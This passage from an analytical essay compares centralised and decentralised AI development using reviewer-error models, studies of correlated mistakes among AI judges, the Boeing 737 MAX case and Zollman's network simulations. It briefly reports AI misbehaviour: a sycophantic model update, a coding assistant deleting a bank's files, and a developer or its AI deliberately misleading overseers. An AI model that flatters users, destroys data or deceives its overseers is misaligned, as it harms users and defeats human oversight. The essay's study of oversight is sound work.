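The institute's other main argument concerns what gets into the data. For example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong with a borrower, and the planner proposes to train a model on recordings of such meetings. Somebody must first decide what to record, perhaps the transcript and the loan's outcome but not the handshake. The institute concludes that a system trained this way cannot detect when its categories no longer fit. OpenAI's flattering update illustrates the danger, since none of the tests behind the release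 measured flattery. But the conclusion goes too far, because an AI reading users' complaints that weekend could have found the word "sycophancy" in them and proposed a test. The institute itself admits that cars now drive themselves, although driving once seemed a skill that nobody could put into words.

The essay also warns that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own money, while a society that dismantles its price system cannot undo the decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not propose dismantling it. The giant firms they foresee would still buy inputs such as flour at market prices and could still go bankrupt.

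### Outcomes that resist prediction

Even a centre that could collect all existing facts might be unable to predict what would happen next. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024), a law professor, argues that no AI in 2005 could have predicted Taylor Swift's worldwide success. He blames missing data rather than randomness, because too many factors contribute to such outcomes and people influence one another. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes one of his examples, in which 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how the families would fare. Their predictions were only slightly better than chance. Newer models might do better, but they would have the same gaps in their data.

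A central overseer therefore could not approve a model simply by having another AI forecast its effects on society. But overseers seldom need a forecast that exact. Sunstein accepts that AI may give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, he cited a study in which only 10 per cent of judges did better than an algorithm. An estimated one-in-fifty chance that a new model will worsen some users' delusions is enough to justify releasing it slowly. Estimates for unprecedented disasters would deserve much less trust.

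AI would also change the economy the centre was trying to understand. Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) points out, acknowledging the economist Don Lavoie, that firms will have AI as well. The planner's AI would have to anticipate the decisions of other AIs about as capable as itself, so greater computing power both helps the planner and makes the economy harder to plan. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that each of these AIs would be modelling all the others.

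A reader of the 2018 post objected that a planner does not need to reproduce anyone's thinking in full, since one person can guess what another wants for lunch without being as clever. Another reader replied with an example in which firms can make a part from either copper or silver. The planner rates the two metals equally, so it expects half the firms to ask for each. But every firm's AI calculates that copper would leave a little metal over, so all the firms ask for copper. When the planner rations copper, they all switch to silver. The planner's model was nearly right about each firm, but its small errors were all in the same direction.

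The original claim was only that AI could never organise an economy *perfectly*, whereas an overseer looking for dangerous models can usually work with rough estimates. Oversight is harder when a developer, or its AI, has reason to hide something, because it may then deliberately mislead the overseer.

This problem of honesty also applies to the café model. A manager who can share her knowledge may not do so truthfully, and she has reason to hold some back if sharing it weakens her bargaining power, much as China's local leaders had reason to misreport their harvests.

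### A headquarters that is never wrong

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare how much each arrangement produces, not how well it corrects mistakes. They also set λ at 1 or more, so joint direction can be useless but never harmful, which rules out the mistakes that matter most. In reality, a headquarters might send all ten cafés the same recipe with an undeclared nut in it. Ten independent managers could make the same mistake, but each would have to make it separately, and if one got it right, the others would have a correct recipe to compare with their own.

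Representing such errors in the model as a lower average λ would still miss part of the problem. Suppose central direction doubles output in most years but poisons some customers in one year. The average may look excellent, but it doesn't show how long the harmful recipe stayed in use, who noticed, or whether a branch manager could stop serving it without permission.

A simulation published in June 2026 has a similar gap. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computational planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. On a score combining shortages, inequality, corruption and other harms, the planner's average loss in the main runs was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. Fernández Salguero explains why this does not show that planning works. The planner, unlike the market firms,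 used a table of what each industry needs from the others. In a typical run, two-fifths of industries had no firm. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, although such violations are one of the main things critics of central power fear.

The café model does show one way that central ownership can weaken error correction. When λ is below 1 + 3α, central ownership can still raise total output because headquarters' effort is so valuable. But the managers, who are best placed to notice local mistakes, have less direct reason to learn about their neighbourhoods than they would as owners, so they pay less attention. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find a more extreme version for society as a whole. In their model, AI advice can become so accurate that people stop making the effort to learn. Because that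 effort also adds to everybody's general knowledge, this knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains good.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this result depends on how readily people give up learning, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. That assumption is hard to defend when AI already predicts protein structures. A narrower worry remains, which is that even if AI's advice is usually right, this matters less if people no longer know enough to check it.

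### When the centre hears its own echo

Central AI can also spoil the evidence it relies on. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with people who each make one independent observation and then keep adjusting their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. An AI takes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and announces an answer, which people then also take into account. The AI revises its answer by the rule

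new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × average of current beliefs

where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. A low ρ means that the AI retrains quickly on what people now think. But what people now think already includes what the AI told them, so quick retraining feeds the system its own output.

The economists measure how far the final consensus lies from the simple average of the original observations, which is the best estimate available. Some ways of weighting people's beliefs bring the consensus closer to that estimate across a wide range of social networks if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none do if it updates too fast. The economists also consider several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, and find that replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic.

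The danger for an overseer is false confirmation. Suppose pharmacists at forty hospitals ask a central AI about the bleeding. It suggests a faulty batch of the blood thinner, and some of them repeat this in their reports. When the AI reads the forty reports, it becomes more confident because many agree with it, although only the first few pharmacists had looked at the pills.

Two of the model's assumptions make the result look worse for the global AI than it may be in practice. First, the local AIs learn from well-informed people. Second, nobody makes a new observation after the start, so no new evidence can correct a mistaken consensus, whereas a real hospital could test the batch. An overseer could reduce the danger by separating original observations from later opinions and by asking some pharmacists for their views before they see the AI's answer.

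A private company could become this kind of centre as easily as a government could. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu called the large language model approach centralising, because developers put all the data they can find into one model. He saw about a 30 per cent chance that competition and easy copying would keep the makers of such models from becoming dominant, though he admitted he had made the figure up. He would prefer more specialised models trained on good data for particular tasks.

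Lack of knowledge was not the only problem with central planning. Acemoglu (2023) argues that Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data would have helped him do this more efficiently. Of the four steps of correction, advanced AI would probably help a centre most with noticing errors and passing on the news. It could have linked the cases of the three bleeding patients on the day the third was admitted, or picked the pharmacist's letter out of thousands of complaints. It would help much less if the person who received the news did not want to act. A fair test of a centralised AI project would therefore measure how long its mistakes last after an outsider points them out, which output figures do not measure.

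## Do several decision-makers let fewer mistakes through than one?

People in authority sometimes ignore good evidence, but they can also weigh it honestly and still get it wrong, as OpenAI's staff did when they released the flattering update. Adding a second decision-maker can prevent some of these honest mistakes or make matters worse, depending on what happens when the two disagree.

### Two reviewers and a split decision

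The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked through this question with a simple model in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). They left out greed and deceit to focus on honest error. In the model, an organisation receives many proposals, some good and some bad. A reviewer approves a good one with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. Any reviewer with some skill has a p₁ higher than p₂, but even skilled reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers can share their yes-or-no verdicts, but not all the information behind them.

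In a polyarchy of two, a proposal goes ahead if either reviewer approves it. The first says yes with probability p. If she says no, which happens with probability 1 − p, the second reviewer looks at it and says yes with probability p. The chance of approval is therefore

p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

In a hierarchy, the proposal needs both reviewers, so the chance is

p × p = p²

The two probabilities of acceptance differ by 2p(1 − p), the probability that the reviewers disagree. The arrangement affects the outcome only in that case, when a polyarchy accepts the proposal and a hierarchy rejects it. The polyarchy therefore lets through more good proposals and more bad ones.

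Which arrangement does better depends on what the disputed proposals are worth. Let a be the share of proposals that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one. The polyarchy does better if

a × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)

and the hierarchy does better if the left side is smaller. The left side reflects the good proposals on which reviewers would split, and the right side the bad ones.

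Suppose developers want to release 1,000 AI models, of which 900 are safe. Each reviewer approves 90 per cent of the safe models and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones.

| | Safe models released (of 900) | Dangerous models released (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) |
| Polyarchy of two | 891 (99%) | 36 (36%) |
| Hierarchy of two | 729 (81%) | 4 (4%) |

Compared with the polyarchy, the hierarchy stops 32 more dangerous models and loses 162 more safe ones. It is the better choice if one dangerous release does more harm than about five safe releases do good. That condition is easily met by a model that could help someone make a weapon, but not by one whose worst fault is awkward Polish. The threshold rises when dangerous models are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the hierarchy would be better only if a dangerous release did more than about 56 times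 as much harm as a safe one does good.

The single reviewer's results lie exactly halfway between the other two, because p is the average of p² and p(2 − p). Adding a second decision-maker therefore makes the outcome more cautious or more permissive, depending on the rule for disagreements. Leaving aside the time and resources the extra review takes, a lone decision-maker never does better than both alternatives.

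A hierarchy in this sense is not the same as centralised development. Independent developers form a polyarchy when any of them could take the same step, such as publishing the weights of a model that can design viruses. A single national project would be a hierarchy if its director and head of safety both had to approve a step, or a lone reviewer if the director decided alone. The American arrangement of late 2026 is partly a hierarchy, because releasing a frontier model requires the developer's decision and, in effect, the government's consent.

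In principle, a central authority can always let its divisions decide for themselves, while independent firms cannot turn themselves into a hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz considered it misleading to conclude that centralisation can therefore never do worse. An authority with the right to intervene is also obliged to do so when something goes wrong, and it must gather information to know when to act. Only a firm commitment to stay out would make it equivalent to a polyarchy. A government that owned five AI laboratories would find that commitment hard to keep after a scandal at one of them.

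Hierarchies typically err by rejecting something good, and this mistake attracts little attention because people do not miss a product they have never seen. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suggests that reviewers are especially likely to reject unfamiliar ideas. Almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, but Xerox saw one. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options. Sah uses both cases to argue for having many independent reviewers, though the second is weaker because one of the two journals later reversed its decision and published the paper.

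Reviewers can also adjust how strict they are to suit the arrangement they work in. According to Sah's summary of his 1986 paper with Stiglitz, a reviewer in a polyarchy should usually set a higher bar than one in a hierarchy, because nobody checks her approvals and others have already rejected some of the proposals she sees. An AI developer thinking of releasing something its rivals have held back is in the same position.

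### One yes among many

The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider what happens when any one of a larger group can act alone. If each of N independent actors has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 88 per cent.

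The actors in this example are not selfish or reckless, and they need not be optimists. In the philosophers' model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. But someone will go ahead if the highest estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, while at least one of four actors does so about half the time.

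Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and once one of them did, the others' restraint made no difference. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five governments must all consent to a beneficial release, and each wrongly objects 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes. A long chain of reviewers is therefore as likely to stop good steps as a large group of independent actors is to take bad ones. But a government can usually lift its veto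 later, while a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

A majority vote would avoid most errors of both kinds. If the five developers voted and kept to the result, they would take the harmful step only if at least three of them misjudged it, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. However, everyone able to take the step would have to vote and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Groups have sometimes coordinated without a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the pause held until a conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

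Actors who cannot talk to one another can still be more careful. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the most pessimistic figures assume people simply follow their own impressions. A more thoughtful person would see that her choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint suggests she has missed something. But if everyone always held back for this reason, nobody would act on good ideas either, so each does best to act on a favourable impression only some of the time.

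In one of the post's examples, 15 researchers separately decide whether to publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. Each researcher's impression is right 75 per cent of the time, and those with a favourable impression should publish about 15 per cent of the time. If they do, a harmful paper is published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their first impression. A beneficial paper stays unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so careful reasoning by each researcher helps, but much less than talking to one another.

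The post cites research in which companies bidding at federal auctions were impressively rational. They faced a similar problem, because the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. AI developers might learn the same caution, though a developer that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason not to.

Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and his colleagues raise this objection themselves, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes it up. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential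 that they benefited from extra boldness. The objection seems strongest when the unilateral act is to reveal a mistake. A norm against acting alone might restrain a reckless AI developer, but it could also deter an employee from reporting the danger.

### Spreading risk and multiplying it

Sah's 1991 article also contains an argument for having more decision-makers. He compares a society's leaders to investment managers who each look after an equal share of its wealth. Suppose each manager has an even chance of gaining 30 per cent or losing 10 per cent in a year, independently of the others. With one manager, society gains 10 per cent a year on average but loses money in half of all years. With four, it loses money only if all four do badly, which happens one year in 16. In this comparison, centralised authority gives the same average result but more volatile outcomes.

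Volatility matters because a society may not recover from a large loss. Sah gives the example of a country whose credit rating collapses, so it has to abandon half-finished projects and pay far more for loans in later years. One bad dictator can bring a country to that point quickly, even if central control has advantages in normal years.

Sah thinks this helps explain why centralised rule produced both Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda. People who cite Singapore as evidence for strong central rule overlook the many other developing countries that had it and did badly. The evidence is loose because he does not separate the effect of centralisation from other differences between these countries. To isolate the effect on volatility, he assumes that centralised and decentralised societies have the same average performance, but he does not claim that this is true.

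The argument suits AI errors that affect only a developer's own users. Suppose that five developers each serve a fifth of the public, and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The expected number of people who receive the advice is the same as with one developer serving everybody. But the chance that the whole public receives it falls from 10 per cent with one developer to one in 100,000 with five, if the five err independently.

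Averaging does not help when one actor can harm everyone. In Sah's model, one leader's good performance makes up for another's bad one, but if one developer's model helps somebody start a pandemic, the care taken by the other four does not protect their users. The chance of disaster is then 41 per cent with five developers and 10 per cent with one. Sah and Stiglitz noted in 1985 that the case for hierarchy may be stronger where one organisation's decisions affect others.

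The comparison assumes that the single project is as careful as each of the five. It would have to misjudge the danger 41 per cent of the time to be as risky as the five together. That rate is high but conceivable for a project that has no independent critics and relies on an AI that repeats the project's opinions back to it.

### Reviewers who share their mistakes

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, so that one reviewer's failure to see a danger does not make the next reviewer more likely to miss it. Now suppose that two reviewers share one judgement 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they rely on the same test, and judge independently the rest of the time. The hierarchy then passes

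0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6%

of dangerous models instead of 4 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Polyarchy, independent judgements | 99% | 36% |
| Polyarchy, 60% shared | 93.6% | 26.4% |
| Hierarchy, independent judgements | 81% | 4% |
| Hierarchy, 60% shared | 86.4% | 13.6% |

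When reviewers share the same judgement, both arrangements act more like a single reviewer. The hierarchy loses much of its protection against dangerous models, and the polyarchy gives fewer safe models a second chance. However, the unilateralist's curse also weakens. If all five developers in the earlier example shared one judgement 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 41 to about 22 per cent. Developers who think differently are better at catching one another's mistakes, but they also make a wider variety of mistakes between them.

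Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. This matters for anyone who asks a second model to check the first, and for developers who use models to evaluate other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on many right answers. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On the larger one, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. (These figures count matching wrong answers, so this 60 per cent is a different quantity from the one in the example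 above.)

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to 20 employers clearly did not give applicants 20 independent chances.

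Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each possible answer. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

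They also asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41. Goel and colleagues warn that as people come to rely on AI to find mistakes they cannot see themselves, different models may increasingly miss the same mistakes.

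Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

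n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4. On 300 cases from a dataset about safety, the correlation was 0.60. In the two-reviewer example, the share of common judgements is equal to the correlation, so 60 per cent is a realistic figure for a pair of frontier models acting as reviewers.

Choosing models from different companies did not help. Frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 on the general cases, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Frontier models and smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five of these weaker models to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On the safety cases, a majority vote of the mixed panel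 was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the three frontier judges, but on the general cases the mixed panel did slightly worse than those three. A less capable reviewer can therefore help by making different mistakes, but this does not always compensate for its higher number of mistakes.

Correlations between pairs may also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, whereas a calculation based on how often pairs failed together predicted 2.3 per cent. The gap is based on only 17 problems, so its size is uncertain.

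*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in estimating quantities, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65 independent estimators. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A lone dissenting model is therefore worth checking when looking for errors, although its disagreement alone doesn't show whether it is right.

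*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found one exception. Eight of the models had very similar patterns of error, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Shared errors are common but not inevitable, so an overseer would have to measure them for the task in question.

All these studies test models, and companies may not misjudge releases in the same way, as human judgement may be more varied. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Adding a human reviewer to an AI reviewer may therefore catch more mistakes than adding a second AI. But people's judgements also stop being independent when they rely on the same evidence, as ten companies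 do if they all hire the same auditor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had deliberately relied on one another's judgements. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner. Regulators elsewhere almost always accepted the decision of the country that built an aircraft, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, so European airlines flew Boeing's jets with little independent review by the European regulator. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that China and the United States had agreed in 2017 to recognise each other's standards. The FAA had delegated key assessments to Boeing's own employees, according to a consultant quoted by Claims Journal (2020). An aircraft might therefore appear to be approved by several authorities when much of the judgement behind it came from one company.

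That judgement was wrong about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The original version, designed for high-speed turns, was relatively benign, but Boeing then modified it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel asked whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody had dealt with the possible consequences. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel also found that Boeing had withheld important information from regulators and pilots, and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

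In the terms of the two-reviewer example, this was a hierarchy whose reviewers shared nearly all their judgements. More independent reviews would have given others a chance to notice the fault. But foreign engineers might have missed it too if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell crews what to do if a similar problem occurred, and the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346.

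This time other regulators did not wait for the FAA. China quickly grounded the aircraft, which set off bans around the world, according to Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX*. Britain and the European Union banned it as a precaution. The European regulator said it was too early to draw conclusions about the cause, according to The Points Guy's *Why the FAA Was the Last to Ground the 737 MAX*. On 13 March, Palazzo and Whitley (2019) reported in *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* that American officials were still defending the aircraft after the European ban. The FAA grounded it later that day, after investigators had found a piece of wreckage and obtained flight data that showed similarities to the first crash.

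The regulators disagreed about what to do before the cause was known. The FAA waited for evidence linking the crashes, while the others thought a second crash was reason enough to ground the plane. Different interests may also have contributed, since Boeing was the largest American exporter and had influence in the United States that it lacked abroad.

The case supports having several authorities with the power to stop something, but the benefit was limited, because the FAA grounded the aircraft only a few days after the others. All of them could have grounded it after the first crash, but it kept flying for more than four months. Their decisions in March were not entirely independent, because China's ban encouraged others to follow. Regulators can copy caution as easily as they copy approval. Copying caution probably protected passengers here, but it would have been an expensive mistake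 if the crashes had been unrelated.

Afterwards, foreign regulators took back some of the work they had left to the FAA. Within two weeks of the second crash, Canada and the European Union planned to review Boeing's changes themselves (Reints, 2019, *Canadian and European Regulators to Certify Boeing 737 Max Changes*). When the FAA ended its 20-month grounding in November 2020, regulators abroad checked the FAA's work before letting the aircraft return. These checks duplicated effort and kept the aircraft on the ground for longer, but they gave the regulators a second opinion at least partly independent of the FAA.

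Each regulator could also keep the aircraft out of its own airspace whatever the FAA decided. Governments have much less control over open-weight AI models, so independent reviews would be most useful before release.

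## Does competition between developers bring errors to light?

Foreign aviation regulators began checking the FAA's work closely only after two crashes. Competing AI developers might find one another's mistakes sooner, because each has its own engineers and tests and gains if customers learn a rival's model is worse. The idea that competition reveals what nobody knew comes largely from Hayek, who set it out in a 1968 lecture translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002).

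### Learning from disappointment

Hayek pointed out that nobody would hold a contest if they already knew who would win. Competition between firms is likewise useful only when nobody already knows what people want and the cheapest way to supply it. People learn from failed expectations and bring their plans closer to the facts, which Hayek called negative feedback. For example, a baker who expects to sell 200 rye loaves and sells 60 learns that he overestimated demand, and bakes fewer the next week.

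By contrast, Hayek thought that only the managers' knowledge could affect decisions in an organisation. He also admitted that nobody can test his theory in the cases that matter. To measure how many hidden facts competition uncovers, an observer would have to know them all beforehand, and then there would be no need to compete. The only test is to compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and Hayek thought history clearly showed that the competitive ones discover more. The history of AI is too short for such a comparison, and nobody can count the errors that remain undiscovered.

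Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* applies Hayek's argument to AI. Independent projects run more experiments in parallel. Users and developers abandon the approaches that fail, and other projects copy those that succeed. A centralised project runs fewer experiments and selects only what its leaders can recognise as valuable. The institute says that when centralised projects fail, "they fail completely" and lose what they had learned.

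That last claim is too strong. China's government kept its grain quotas after the famine but took much less grain, so it had evidently learned something. A single AI project that withdrew a bad model would still have its staff, its records and its older models. But its users would be worse off than those of a company with competitors, because they could not switch to another developer's model while they waited for a replacement.

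Having more projects also helps less if they all try the same thing. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the leading companies were all pursuing autonomous systems that outperform people, and neglected technology designed to help people work together. It estimated that Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 staff, and that this was roughly as much per employee as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. Several companies that train similar models in similar ways may discover little more than one company would, which fits the evidence that their models make correlated errors.

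### Who loses when a model is unsafe

Some faults in AI models become obvious without an investigation. If a coding assistant deletes a bank's files, the bank changes supplier, and the developer that loses the contract wants to know why. Competition helps because the bank has other suppliers to choose from, and because a rival's better product shows that the fault was avoidable.

Many safety faults do not reduce the developer's sales, because customers are unaware of them, enjoy them (as with GPT-4o's flattery) or are not the people harmed. The pressure to fix them then has to come from something else, such as a lawsuit, a regulator's order or an embarrassing test result in the newspapers. Each of these requires somebody to find the fault first and tell others about it.

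A developer has a reason to look for faults in a rival's model, but it also has reasons to keep quiet about them. Its own model may have the same faults, and if it publishes embarrassing tests of the rival's model, it can expect the rival to do the same.

### Zollman's four researchers

Suppose developers did look hard for errors and told one another everything they found. A model in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) suggests that sharing everything can sometimes lead a group to the wrong answer.

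Zollman imagines four medical researchers who know an old treatment well and are unsure whether a new one is better. Each uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. Only two of them, C and D, favour the new one, so only they learn anything about it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get slightly disappointing results. Such a result has a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and 60 per cent if it is worse. All four then hear both results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

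| Researcher | Chance she gives that the new treatment is better | Treatment she tries | Chance she gives after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% |

Everyone now puts the chance that the new treatment is better below 50 per cent, so nobody tries it again. They learn nothing about it from using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. Even when the new treatment is better, two disappointing results occur 16 per cent of the time. If D had known only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56 per cent and run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

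Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment she prefers, sees her own results and those of the people she is connected to, and updates her beliefs. The simulation ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better. Zollman compared a circle, where each researcher hears only from her two neighbours, with a group where everybody hears from everybody. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the circle reached the correct conclusion more often but took much longer. In the circle, a series of unlucky results misleads only a few people at first, so others continue the experiments that can correct the mistake. Good results also spread slowly through the circle, which is why it takes longer to reach agreement.

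If the first two companies to try a new way of detecting deception in AI models get poor results by chance and publish them, the whole industry may drop the method even though it works. A company that had not seen those results might keep testing the method and find that it does.

Stubborn researchers can also help a group keep pursuing several approaches. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman finds that limiting information and giving researchers extreme initial beliefs each preserve a division of labour, but that a group with both never reaches agreement. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), Wu and O'Connor warn that any mechanism that keeps researchers trying different approaches can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. In a separate simulation, Wu found that groups whose members copied any solution better than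 their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. AI companies that all imitate the current leader may therefore stop exploring too early.

### How narrow the conditions are

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different numbers and found that the benefit of hearing from fewer researchers mostly disappeared. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, so they are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and there was no difference at 52.5 per cent.

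The advantage of restricting communication also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the circle reached it in every run. But the connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the circle took 1,977. Restricting communication helps only when the group is small, each batch of evidence is small and the options are nearly equal.

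Rosenstock and her colleagues doubt that many real research communities meet these conditions, but research on some AI safety problems might. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, even large trials may not show which of two methods prevents it better. Flattery is much easier to study, because a few hundred conversations would reveal it.

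Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding data, even for hard problems. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks unpromising, and the community can demand more evidence before it rejects anything. They also cite simulations in which better-connected groups did better when some members only wanted to persuade the others. This situation seems closer to that of AI companies, which have products to sell.

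Zollman's model does not justify corporate secrecy. The researchers in his circle see fewer results, but they see good and bad ones alike. A company can publish its successes and withhold its failures, which gives everyone else a biased sample. The best arrangement for finding errors would probably combine independent lines of research with open results, and AI companies have tried this at least once.

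### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the exercise: companies publish much of this kind of research late or never, which can leave blind spots, and no single team can think of every useful test.

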